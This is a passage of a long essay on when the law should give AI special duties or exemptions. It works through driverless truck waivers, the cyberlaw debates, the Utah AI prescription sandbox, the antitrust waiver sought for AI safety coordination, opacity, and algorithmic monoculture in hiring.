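# AI exceptionalism in regulation: when special rules or exemptions for AI are justified

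## What AI exceptionalism means and which rules AI already faces

AI exceptionalism is the view that the law should treat artificial intelligence differently from other technologies, or from people who do the same task. Lawyers took the argument from earlier disputes over the internet and robots, and it now comes up in most areas of regulation that AI touches. Some supporters want the law to impose extra duties on AI, while others want it to exempt AI from duties that apply to everyone else.

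Driverless trucks have produced both requests. US federal rules require the driver of a truck that has stopped on a highway or its shoulder to set out reflective triangles or flares, but a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this. In 2023 the self-driving vehicle developers Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, to let such trucks use warning beacons mounted on the cab instead. The agency decided that the companies had supplied too little data, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*, and published its refusal in December 2024 (FMCSA, 2024). By April 2026 Aurora was running trucks with the beacons under a limited exemption, according to Overdrive's *Autonomous trucking firms want warning-device waiver extension* (2026). In *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe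 Operation* (2026), FMCSA invited comments on Aurora's application for a five-year exemption.

State legislators have sought an extra duty for autonomous trucks and buses. Safety+Health's *Nevada bill would require human operators in autonomous trucks and buses* describes a proposal by State Senator James Ohrenschall to ban those weighing more than 26,000 pounds from Nevada's highways unless a trained operator is on board. The operator would need a commercial driver's license and would have to sit where they could take over if the automated system failed.

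Aurora and Ohrenschall want opposite things, but each is asking for a departure from a baseline rule, the rule that would govern the activity if nobody made an exception for AI. Such a departure can be right, but it is special pleading when the person asking for it shows no difference relevant to the rule. Aurora can at least point to one, the empty cab. In 2024 it was still unclear whether beacons warn approaching drivers as well as triangles do, which a company can measure.

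The arguments for a human operator are more mixed. The fear that the automated system will fail at speed bears directly on highway safety. But The Trucker's *Teamsters call on Texas lawmakers to support driverless vehicle bill* reports that Brent Taylor, a Teamsters official who backed a similar bill in Texas, also appealed to the mortgages and medical bills of the many Texans who drive for a living. Job losses are a serious matter, and a legislature may openly pass laws to limit them, but they are not evidence that a driverless truck is unsafe. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Embracing the future*, concludes that the real purpose of these bills is to protect existing jobs. That inference seems too quick to me, because a weak argument for a rule does not refute a better argument for the same rule.

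Critics of the AI industry mostly use the term for relief from rules. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) defines AI exceptionalism as treating AI as novel enough to warrant special forms of governance, liability waivers and deferred accountability. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout lists what AI companies have requested: immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state laws. These are fair examples, but a definition limited to them would exclude the Nevada bill, whose supporters also base their case on AI being different.

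### Where the argument comes from

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a University of Chicago conference on the law of the internet, in effect, that its topic was not a distinct legal subject. The title of his paper, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), refers to a course that a former dean of the law school was proud Chicago did not offer. Plenty of cases involve horses, including disputes over sales, races and kicks, but a student who read only those cases would learn little about contracts or injuries, because the principles that decide them are general. Easterbrook also said that lawyers' predictions about technology, including his own, are usually wrong, and he expected whatever he knew about computer networks to be out of date within five years. On this view, law tailored to the technology would be based on mistaken ideas about it.

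He mostly advised leaving the law alone. He thought cheaper copying might justify more prosecutors, but not changes to the substance of the law. But even he, the best-known opponent of special treatment, accepted new rules where existing law was unclear or missing. He thought lawmakers should clear up any existing right that networks had made uncertain, and he wanted property rights in internet domain names, which people were then claiming first-come, first-served.

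Lawrence Lessig replied three years later in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), where he asked why it is harder to keep pornography from children online than in a shop. The statute and the social disapproval can be identical in both places, but a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, and the operator of a 1990s website could not. The law had relied on sellers being able to see their customers, which nobody had needed to write down. Lessig identified four constraints on behavior: law, social norms, markets, and architecture, which means the physical surroundings or, on a network, the code. When the architecture changes, an unchanged law may constrain people less than before. The triangle rule is the same sort of case, because whoever wrote it assumed there would be a person in the cab.

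Lessig's discussion of spam also counts against Easterbrook's view of costs. A list of ten million email addresses sold for about $100, so a sender could profit even if almost nobody answered. Lessig thought the law should make spam expensive again, through the old law of trespass or a new requirement to label the messages. So a difference of degree can call for a legal response, which may still be a general rule.

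Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, extended the argument to robots and AI. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) first sets aside two positions. On a very weak view, a technology is exceptional once people see a need for new laws about it. AI easily meets this standard. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law, though the count doesn't show whether the bills were needed. On the strong view, which some early internet writers held, the technology is a sovereign territory that no existing legal system may govern.

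Calo took a middle position. Under Calo's definition, a technology is exceptional when its spread into ordinary life requires systematic change to law or legal institutions in order to reproduce an existing balance of values or, if necessary, displace it. Small adjustments to a doctrine do not count. Calo's historical candidates include the railroad, which arguably helped make negligence a general measure of liability, and radio, for which the United States created a separate commission in the 1920s.

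Calo expected robots to qualify because of three properties:

- Embodiment: software that controls a machine can injure people physically.
- Emergence: the system does things, useful or harmful, that nobody anticipated.
- Social valence: people react to robots as if they were alive. Calo cites a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty meters under machine-gun fire to rescue one.

Much of the legal argument depends on emergence. A person who sues over an injury normally has to show that the defendant could have foreseen it. If emergent behavior causes an injury that nobody could have foreseen, the victim goes without compensation. Ensuring that injured people can still recover their losses then means changing the rule. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher found Calo largely persuasive and noted that in most of the examples, somebody suffers harm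 and nobody is liable.

Jack Balkin of Yale Law School admired the article but rejected its starting point, the idea that a technology has essential qualities from which lawyers can work out its legal problems. Balkin argued in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that people keep finding new uses for things. Thirty years earlier, for example, one might have called making calls away from home the essence of a cell phone. He also thought physical injury stands out to lawyers who think about robots partly because earlier law had restricted claims for other kinds of harm. Judges had limited liability for purely economic losses from digital technology, and Congress had given online services immunity from many claims.

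Balkin preferred to ask how the law should divide responsibility among the humans around a machine. He also described a "substitution effect," in which people use robots and AI in place of humans, but only in certain ways and for certain purposes. For example, a program can replace a doctor in renewing a prescription but not in answering to the patient for a mistake.

Meg Leta Jones wanted to drop exceptionalism altogether. In *Does Technology Drive Law?*, Jones (2017) reasoned that if a technology's properties drove legal change, the same sequence of events should follow wherever the technology arrived. Jones looked at the printing press, cameras, computers, drones and the internet in different cultures and found no such regularity; the legal responses were varied, messy and political. Jones also describes a 2016 workshop in Washington on autonomous systems, where industry representatives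 stressed how ordinary driverless cars were, since cars on sale already had cruise control and could park themselves. Others stressed the upheaval to come. Everyone seemed to understand that "not new" meant no new rules. Yet Jones notes that people also argue that some technologies are too innovative for anyone to regulate in advance. If people can use newness to argue for both more and less regulation, it is a poor reason for either. Jones and Margot Kaminski have since applied this approach to AI-generated speech in The Yale Law Journal, emphasizing how law shapes technology.

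Jones's history is evidence against the claim that a technology's properties determine the right law for it. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a particular rule can stop working when a fact behind it disappears, as happened with the triangles and the shopkeeper's eyes. Calo has moved partway toward the critics. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, he accepted exceptionalism only about how people perceive technology, and denied that he meant technology is actually different. Jones also quotes the legal scholar Tim Wu's remark that exceptionalism depends on what the exception is to. For AI in the United States, at least five kinds of rule could serve as that baseline.

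### The rules AI already meets

The most demanding kind of rule is premarket review. A company that wants to sell a new prescription drug must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. Some software that helps diagnose disease counts as a medical device and also goes through review, though often a lighter one. The maker has to produce the evidence and can't sell the product if the evidence is too weak.

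Car manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they can sell a new model without federal approval. The same rule applies to cars with driving software. The regulator acts later, through investigations and recalls, so defects that nobody has noticed stay on the road. If a manufacturer disputes a recall, the government has to prove its case.

After-the-fact liability covers almost everything else that can hurt someone. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue, and in an ordinary negligence case must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure foreseeably caused the injury. The injured person has to bring the case and initially pay for it. Strict liability removes the need to show carelessness, though Calo points out that foreseeability still matters. AI adds the difficulty of deciding whom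 to sue. Balkin lists the owner, the operator, the retailer, the hardware designer and the programmers, and not all of them may have been able to foresee how the injury would happen.

Conduct rules govern what a business does, whatever tools it uses. Under consumer protection law, for example, a shop may not mislead its customers, and it makes little difference whether a clerk or a chatbot invents the refund policy. "Fraud is still fraud," writes Dickinson in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which argues for keeping legal change rare and general. The agency or customer who complains must show that the statement was misleading. In discrimination law, the burden of proof can shift to the employer during the case. If a rejected job applicant shows that screening software has a disparate impact, meaning that it turns away a protected group at a markedly higher rate, regardless of intent, the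 employer must then show that the screening is related to the job and necessary for the business. Neither kind of rule requires the business to prove anything before it starts using the software.

Professional licensing applies to people. A doctor must prove competence through a degree, supervised training and examinations before treating anyone, and a licensing board must prove misconduct to revoke the license later. These rules are hard to apply to AI. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements for a company called Doctronic, and the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic's program may renew a licensed provider's existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days.

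The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board's letter strongly recommended suspending the program, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) lists 11 of the board's 14 members as signatories. A human newcomer would have had to show competence before renewing any prescription, whereas Utah is evaluating the program while it runs. Renewing an existing prescription is a much narrower task than practicing medicine, so there is a case for requiring less of the program, but the waiver also changes when the program has to show competence.

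Many requests for an exception work like this one. They move AI from one of these arrangements toward another, and so change who has to prove what, or when. Someone who has to judge such a request can take it in five steps:

1. State the exception, and check what current law already does.
2. Test whether AI differs in a way that matters to the rule.
3. Decide who must prove what.
4. Check whether liability after the harm is enough.
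5. Choose and draft the exception, which may turn out to need no mention of AI at all.

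## Step 1: state the exception and check what current law already does

Requests for special treatment often come as slogans, such as "regulate AI" or "don't stifle innovation", which are too vague to judge. Evaluators should restate each request in one sentence, specifying who would be treated differently, which baseline rule they would depart from, whether they would take on an extra duty or get relief, and which harm is at stake.

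Aurora's request is easy to rewrite as relief for operators of driverless trucks from the federal rule on triangles and flares, where the harm at stake is another driver hitting a stopped truck. The harm is harder to state for Ohrenschall's Nevada bill, which would create an extra duty for owners of heavy autonomous vehicles. If the harm is a crash after the software fails, the baseline is the highway safety rules, but if it is the loss of driving jobs, the baseline is employment law, which mostly lets companies replace workers with machines. A bill that aims to prevent both harms needs a separate sentence for each. Requests for federal preemption also have to be written out, since nobody can judge a proposal to displace "state AI laws" until its sponsors list the laws and the harms they cover.

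The rewritten sentence also has to describe current law correctly. People who say that the law cannot cope with AI may be making any of five complaints, and the remedies differ.

| Complaint | Remedy | Does it call for a rule about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | Extend a general rule, or write a new one | Sometimes |
| A rule applies, but its meaning is unclear | Official guidance, a test case or a clearer definition | Rarely |
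| A rule applies, but nobody enforces it | Staff, money, or more people with the right to sue | No |
| A rule applies, but victims cannot get the evidence | Duties to keep and disclose records, or a change in who must prove what | Sometimes |
| A rule applies and blocks something useful for no good reason | A waiver, or a rewrite of the rule around its purpose | Sometimes |

### How much current law covers

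Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a fellow at the Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law, tried to count the gaps. In Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, Gutierrez describes a review that sampled academic writing on AI from the hard and social sciences. It turned up 50 places where AI had opened a gap in US regulation or was going to. Gutierrez sorted them with a framework adapted from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses:

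- Uncertainty (21 gaps, or 42 percent): it is hard to say whether a rule covers the new thing. The Defense Department defined autonomous weapons in 2012. Some scholars think several weapons it already owns meet the definition, while the government's position was that no such weapons existed yet.
- Targeting (13 gaps, 26 percent): a rule covers AI where that does not serve the rule's purpose, or misses AI where it would. If a drunk person rides home in a fully autonomous car and a malfunction kills somebody, Colorado's drunk-driving law may treat the passenger as an impaired driver.
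- Obsolescence (10 gaps, 20 percent): AI makes a rule pointless or unenforceable. California has required a 20 percent insurance discount for safe drivers since 1988, and the owner of a self-driving car could have a spotless record without ever driving.
- Novelty (6 gaps, 12 percent): AI creates a situation that needs its own response from government. Gutierrez's example is diagnostic software that keeps learning from patients, which makes a randomized trial difficult or impossible.

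Gutierrez concluded that US policy was fairly well suited to absorbing AI, and that adapting existing policies could close even the novel gaps. The diagnostic software is better evidence for this conclusion than for calling the gap "novel", because the FDA already has authority over such software but lacks a suitable test. If the other novel gaps are similar, no rule applies at all in fewer than 12 percent of cases.

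However, the review predates today's general-purpose models, and Gutierrez warned that later uses of AI might change the findings. The count also weights all problems equally, so a flaw in an insurance discount matters as much as a flaw in the rules on weapons. Six gaps out of 50 could still account for most of the harm. The categories describe how well a rule fits the technology, so the count would miss a rule that fits perfectly but that nobody enforces.

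If most gaps are matters of fit, it makes sense to repair existing rules before writing new ones. In *The best way to regulate AI* (2024), Stephen King, who helped draft a submission on AI to an Australian Senate committee for the Productivity Commission, the government's adviser on economic policy, wants regulators to begin by clarifying where existing rules cover AI and bringing test cases to settle doubts. If that isn't enough, lawmakers should amend or extend the rules, as King expects them to do with the approval of vehicles, machinery and medical equipment. New rules come last, and they should be technology-neutral wherever possible, because rules about a specific technology soon become obsolete. Where Australia does need a rule about AI, King would start from one that already exists overseas, since developers might skip a small market with unusual requirements.

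This is a sensible default, but it can be slow. Arnold and Musser (2023), in *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure*, describe how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, applied an old law to data security. The agency first claimed in 2002 that a company could break the law by failing badly to protect customers' personal information. It brought cases against dozens of companies over the next decade, but no court explicitly confirmed its authority until 2015. Thirteen years of uncertainty may be tolerable when the harm is a misleading chatbot and the agency can bring cases in the meantime, but it is much harder to accept when the harm would be severe or irreversible. The order King proposes also depends on good regulators. King thinks Australia has them, but a country without them has less reason to begin by asking its regulators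 to clarify the law.

### Who says existing law is enough

In September 2026, during a public argument over the dangers of advanced AI, several prominent people cited existing laws but drew quite different conclusions.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, posted that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous, unvetted or defective products (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). AI News reported her making the first point in almost the same words in 2023, while she was running the agency. Khan concludes that enforcers should act now. *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026) introduces an interview about her op-ed, whose title ends with "Use Them," on the same subject.

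But Khan does not think that current law is sufficient. In early October she said that "Congress needs to legislate" and cited railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as earlier examples, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The two statements are consistent, because a prosecutor can use existing laws while a legislature works on better ones.

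Attorney General Todd Blanche also began from existing law. Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026) quotes him saying "there's a lot of criminal laws" and promising to investigate anybody associated with AI who broke them, but adding that regulating AI was not the Justice Department's role. Two weeks later, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026) reported that he opposed new legislation. Criminal law alone would be a narrow basis for that position, because it mostly punishes people who intended harm or knew they were risking it, and many of the harms people fear from AI would come from products whose makers expected them to work.

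Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, relied mainly on markets in arguing against new AI laws. He told a conference in mid-September that "the market forces are already there" and that companies should decide for themselves not to release dangerous products (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language report, also has him arguing that AI is only hardware and software made by people, so people and existing laws can govern it. Later that week, at a meeting on AI with King Charles, he advised lawmakers to regulate products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). This differs from wanting no new laws, because a rule about products can be both new and strict. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so it would lose money if regulation slowed them down, which is a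 reason to check Huang's argument but does not refute it.

State attorneys general enforce many existing consumer protection laws. In late September, a bipartisan group of 26 of them asked Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). The request does not prove a gap in current law, because officials often welcome new law in their field. But these attorneys general know from their own cases what current laws let them do, and they did not think those laws were enough.

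### When a law covers a harm only on paper

A law does little about a harm if its enforcers lack staff, money or access to evidence. In August 2023 Arnold and Musser observed that the FTC had published many blog posts about AI but had not yet accused any AI company of breaking the law. They thought the agency might still be learning about the technology, and might also have wanted a long record of public guidance first so that no company could complain that it lacked fair notice.

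The agency has since used its powers on AI. In December 2023 the FTC announced that it was banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition, which it said the company had deployed without reasonable safeguards. Rite Aid used the software in its stores, so the case shows that existing law reaches companies that deploy AI, but it is weaker evidence about companies that develop it. In September 2025, after Khan had left, the FTC began asking seven companies, including Meta and xAI, how they test AI "companions" for safety. A year later it confirmed a broader investigation of several AI companies.

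Arnold and Musser want agencies to have more resources, but they doubt any budget would be large enough if only agencies could sue. Congress faced the same problem with pollution in the 1970s and let private citizens sue companies that broke the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. In 1991 it gave a similar right to people who received junk faxes and robocalls. Arnold and Musser say these lawsuits played an important part in reducing both harms. Legislators could do the same for laws that already cover AI, without writing a new rule on what AI may do.

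Private lawsuits also matter when an agency's leaders do not want to act. Khan advised people to take reports of the latest FTC investigation "with a huge grain of salt" because the agency's chair had said that President Trump decides what it does. A new AI statute would have the same weakness if the same agency enforced it. New York City's law specifically for hiring software, which required audits and notices, also failed.

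Victims may also be unable to use their right to sue. Until the middle of the 19th century, American rules of evidence barred testimony from anyone with an interest in the outcome of a case, so people injured in a stagecoach crash could sue the driver but could not testify about the crash or their own pain. Injured factory workers could also sue their employers, but suing was so burdensome that the right had little effect. States eventually replaced those lawsuits with administrative schemes that paid workers without requiring them to prove fault.

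Someone who loses welfare benefits because of a faulty model may struggle to prove it, even if the law forbids the mistake, because the government office or its software supplier holds the records. Arnold and Musser suggest asking whether people who bring such claims can force the other side to disclose evidence such as training data. A duty to keep and disclose records could reasonably mention AI if AI systems make decisions without leaving the paperwork that a human official would leave.

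A law may produce few cases because nobody enforces it, because its victims lack evidence, or because everybody obeys it. You can find out which by looking at whether people complain, whether anybody investigates, and where cases fail. An agency with thousands of complaints and two lawyers needs more lawyers. If claimants keep losing because they can't show how the software reached its decision, more lawyers at the agency won't help them much, but access to the records might.

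### Sorting one request: the antitrust waiver

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on leading AI companies to set safety standards together. As Ingham reports, he asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law so that they could. The waiver would give the companies that build the most capable models relief from the law against collusion between competitors. It is meant to keep companies from releasing dangerous models because they are afraid of falling behind. Antitrust law guards against a different harm, since companies that agree not to compete can raise prices and shut out newcomers. A statement of the exception should name both harms, because the waiver might reduce one and increase the other.

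Amodei wanted the waiver for certain kinds of conversations about safety. Antitrust law does not forbid competitors to talk. Whether a discussion of testing methods would break the law depends on what the companies agree to do and what commercial information they exchange, so this complaint is mostly about an unclear rule. The Justice Department already has a procedure for telling businesses in any industry whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. If the department says the talks are lawful, the companies need no waiver.

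Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that some AI companies have asked for much more, approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development. Current law is clear enough here, because competitors who agree to produce less, or to produce later, are doing roughly what antitrust law exists to stop. The companies therefore have to argue that the law blocks something useful for no good reason. Critics have given reasons to refuse the exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival developer Cohere, called Amodei's plan for joint standards a "cartel by any other name". Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, urged skepticism about attempts to get around antitrust law, partly because open models, which anyone can download, threaten the leading companies' business.

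The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. This objection is weaker, because a company that sincerely believed the race was dangerous might well want both. But if it got the regulation, it might no longer need the exemption, because developers do not have to agree among themselves on a limit that Congress imposes on all of them.

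Khan would classify the race itself as a harm that existing law covers but nobody is acting on. Khan's post cited a 1934 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, about a company that sold children candy in packages with an element of gambling. Rivals had to copy the practice or lose sales. The Court held that the FTC could treat this as unfair competition because it penalized rivals who felt a strong moral duty not to copy it. Khan argued that the same law could apply to an AI developer that behaves dangerously while knowing that its rivals may feel forced to follow. If so, the government could act against the race without granting any exemptions. But AI models are very different from penny candy, and the FTC would need a test case to find out whether the courts agree.

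Only the joint slowdown clearly needs an exception. Its supporters would still have to explain why AI companies should get one when carmakers worried about safety are not allowed to agree with each other to delay new models.

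## Step 2: test whether AI differs in a way that matters to the rule

Most people who ask for an exception begin by listing the ways AI is unusual. In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Arkoudas considers the common ones, including AI's new abilities and the speed of its progress, and argues that being different is not in itself a reason for stricter rules. Arkoudas compares AI with blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies. Friends might use one to track the books they lend each other, which no regulator needs to care about. If criminals use one to launder money, the law should target the laundering, which is a much older problem than blockchain.

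Arkoudas also wrote that errors in ordinary software had done far more damage than AI. Past damage is a poor guide to systems whose abilities are growing this fast, but the argument about blockchain doesn't depend on that comparison. Two checks show whether a difference matters to a particular rule. The first is whether AI breaks an assumption behind the rule, as the empty cab does with the rule on warning triangles. The second, the same-treatment test, is whether you would accept the same exception for a person or a non-AI product with the same property.

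Suppose a trucker with a disability can drive safely but cannot climb down to set out warning triangles. Anyone who thinks cab-mounted beacons are good enough for Aurora's trucks should let this driver use them too, and then the rule might as well permit them on every truck. The test also applies to extra duties. A legislator who wants an operator aboard every driverless truck in case the software fails should ask whether a human driver with the same crash record would need a second person in the cab.

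Seven differences come up most often. Each would break an assumption in existing law, but older things share all of them to some extent.

| Claimed difference | Assumption it would break | Older things that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Whoever makes a decision can explain it | Human hunches, drugs whose mechanism is unknown |
| Change after release | The product in use is the one that somebody tested | Ordinary software, professionals who learn or decline |
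| One system making millions of decisions | A person whom one decision-maker wrongly rejects can try another | Credit reports, standardized tests |
| Generality of purpose | The maker knows what the product is for | Telephones, computers |
| Many firms in the supply chain | An injured person can trace the fault to a firm | Car parts, outsourced work |
| Unpredictable output | Somebody could have foreseen the harm | Animals, employees |
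| Acting without supervision | A person is present who can notice and stop | Elevators, staff on a night shift |

### Opacity and the demand for explanations

A machine-learning system may perform billions of computations to turn an input into an output, and these don't follow any line of reasoning a person would recognize. Herbosch writes in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that even the developers of many such systems cannot explain the outputs.

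The law often tolerates products that experts cannot fully explain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled account of how it works, because trials showed that it was effective. A regulator that approves drugs on such evidence has no good reason to refuse diagnostic software with equally good trials merely because nobody can explain its output.

Other rules do depend on reasons. A welfare office that rejects an application usually has to say why, and so does a lender that refuses credit. Philosophers disagree over whether such rules should be stricter for machines than for officials. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think they should not. They argue that people are opaque too, since they often decide on a hunch and find the reasons afterward, and we don't expect them to explain their decisions by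 describing what happened in their brains. The paper recommends explaining a machine's decision as we explain a person's, by what it took into account and what it was trying to achieve. A description of the system's internal structure would be unnecessary and often less useful.

A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, reaches a similar conclusion about government decisions for a more practical reason. If an agency has to give the same kind of explanation whether or not it used AI, it remains fully responsible for the decision, and the citizen can question the decision in ordinary language.

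Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that the hidden part of human decision-making is stable, much the same from person to person, and safe, while the hidden part of AI is none of these. People are racist in predictable ways, for example, whereas software might discriminate in new ways and conceal them better. Hill then applies the same-treatment test. If new kinds of humans appeared as quickly as new AI systems do, with equally varied and possibly indifferent minds, we should not let them make our decisions either. Hill therefore sees no double standard, since the stricter rule would apply to anyone with that kind of opacity.

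This is the right way to argue, but I doubt that Hill's conclusion follows. Human judgment is less uniform than Hill suggests, since two officials can decide the same case differently. Hill also admits that AI could give plausible reasons that hide how it really decides, and then a duty to give reasons would not help much. If a system might be unstable or unsafe, the obvious remedy is to test it, and software is easier to test than people. A regulator can give a program a thousand invented loan applications, changing one fact at a time, while a loan officer would get tired and start to remember them.

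The argument for a double standard is better when machines malfunction. If a self-driving car brakes hard on an empty road, "it detected an obstacle" is the kind of reason a driver would give. It may be true, but an engineer repairing the car needs to know which sensor or piece of code failed. But accident investigators already ask this about aircraft and elevators, so the stricter standard applies to machines in general.

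Asking who needs the explanation resolves much of the disagreement. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the kind of reasons an official would have to give. Someone investigating a malfunction needs the design, the logs and access to the software. A rule can require more records of what software does than of what a clerk does, because software has no privacy to protect. But a law requiring all AI to be "explainable" would serve neither the applicant nor the investigator well, and it might make AI less accurate. Herbosch describes a dispute over whether restricting developers to explainable systems reduces accuracy, or whether explanations improve the systems over time by helping people supervise them.

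### Change after release

A safety test is useful only if people go on using the version that passed it. AI models meet this condition to varying degrees. Arkoudas stresses that a model stops learning when its training ends, while Herbosch notes that some systems can keep training during use. Even after a model stops learning, its users end up with a different one if the developer replaces it or a customer adapts it.

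Here the result of the same-treatment test depends on the comparison. A drug company can't change the ingredients of a pill and rely on the old trials, but a surgeon can learn a new technique without returning to medical school. Zerilli and colleagues prefer the comparison with surgeons and suggest that compulsory software maintenance could play the role of continuing education.

The better comparison depends on how large and sudden the change is. A surgeon changes slowly, among colleagues who may notice if the work gets worse, but a developer could replace a model in a thousand hospitals overnight, which is closer to changing the pill. A small fix to the same model is more like a routine update to ordinary software. A rule that requires new tests after a significant change would cover both cases without mentioning AI. Software that learns continuously, like the diagnostic program in Gutierrez's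 review, remains the hard case.

### One system, millions of decisions

Suppose five employers each use a screener that wrongly rejects a qualified person 20 percent of the time. If the screeners make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent. If all five use the same model, and it always gives the same answer about the same person, the chance is 20 percent.

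If 10,000 qualified people apply to all five employers, about 3 of them get five rejections when the screeners are independent, compared with 2,000 when the employers share a model. Both cases produce 10,000 wrong rejections out of 50,000 applications, so a regulator who inspected the employers one by one would find a 20 percent error rate at each and see no difference. To detect the difference, the regulator would have to track applicants across employers.

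Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture: many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, using either their own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared ranking. The shared ranking can be the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better employees on average if each used its own. This happens because a second, independent ranking adds information, even when it is less accurate.

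Later papers examined the effects on applicants. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes how shared systems could cause the same people to be rejected everywhere, and *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that this is unfair even when the algorithm is accurate overall.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured how often applicants were rejected for every position they applied to. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, and came from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation for any of them. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, the researchers in effect replaced each person who had applied to ten positions with ten people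 who had applied to one each. The real rate was higher than the chance rate, however many positions people had applied to.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, including models for jobs they had never sought. Every applicant passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers simulated applicants who chose only among jobs linked to their own by shared applicants. These applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

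These figures count shared rejections, which may not be shared errors. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure how good the applicants were, and some of the 4 percent may have been unsuited to all ten jobs. The researchers compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 applications with invented résumés to 108 large American companies. Rejections there matched the chance rate, which the researchers take as a sign that the excess in their own data may come from relying on a single vendor. I find this comparison weak because the economists made the invented applicants about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree on who was worst, whereas real applicants differ in ability. The data do show that 42 models each served more than one company, although few people applied to two positions that used the same model.

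Raghavan has since become less worried about the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms that hire one person each. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If the firms rank separately, the same candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one in three either way.

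This is a good reply to the claim that shared screening raises unemployment, but it only works where the number of places is fixed. A bank that wrongly refuses a borrower need not lend the money to someone else, so a shared error in lending could mean fewer loans.

The same people could also miss out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. The pymetrics system is a counterexample, at least in the short run, because the company reused a person's game results for 330 days. A candidate who played badly in January would still have the same result when applying for jobs in October.

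Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared system may never discover good candidates whom it underrates at first. In their simulations, firms with separate information did better over time than firms that shared a single source of the same quality. Firms that pooled everything they knew did best, but it is unclear whether competing firms would do this in practice. A single algorithm might also make discrimination easier to detect.

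In the same-treatment test, the closest older comparison is probably a credit report. A mistake in one can follow a person from lender to lender, and American law has let people see and dispute their files since the 1970s. If every employer in a city used the same paper personality test, the same people would fail everywhere. So the difference is real, but it comes from shared screening, with or without AI. A good rule would cover every service that screens people for many employers, and would let somebody track what happens to applicants across those employers. Discrimination law is not enough, because a person whom every employer rejects for playing a game badly may have no protected characteristic to sue over.

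### Generality and the supply chain

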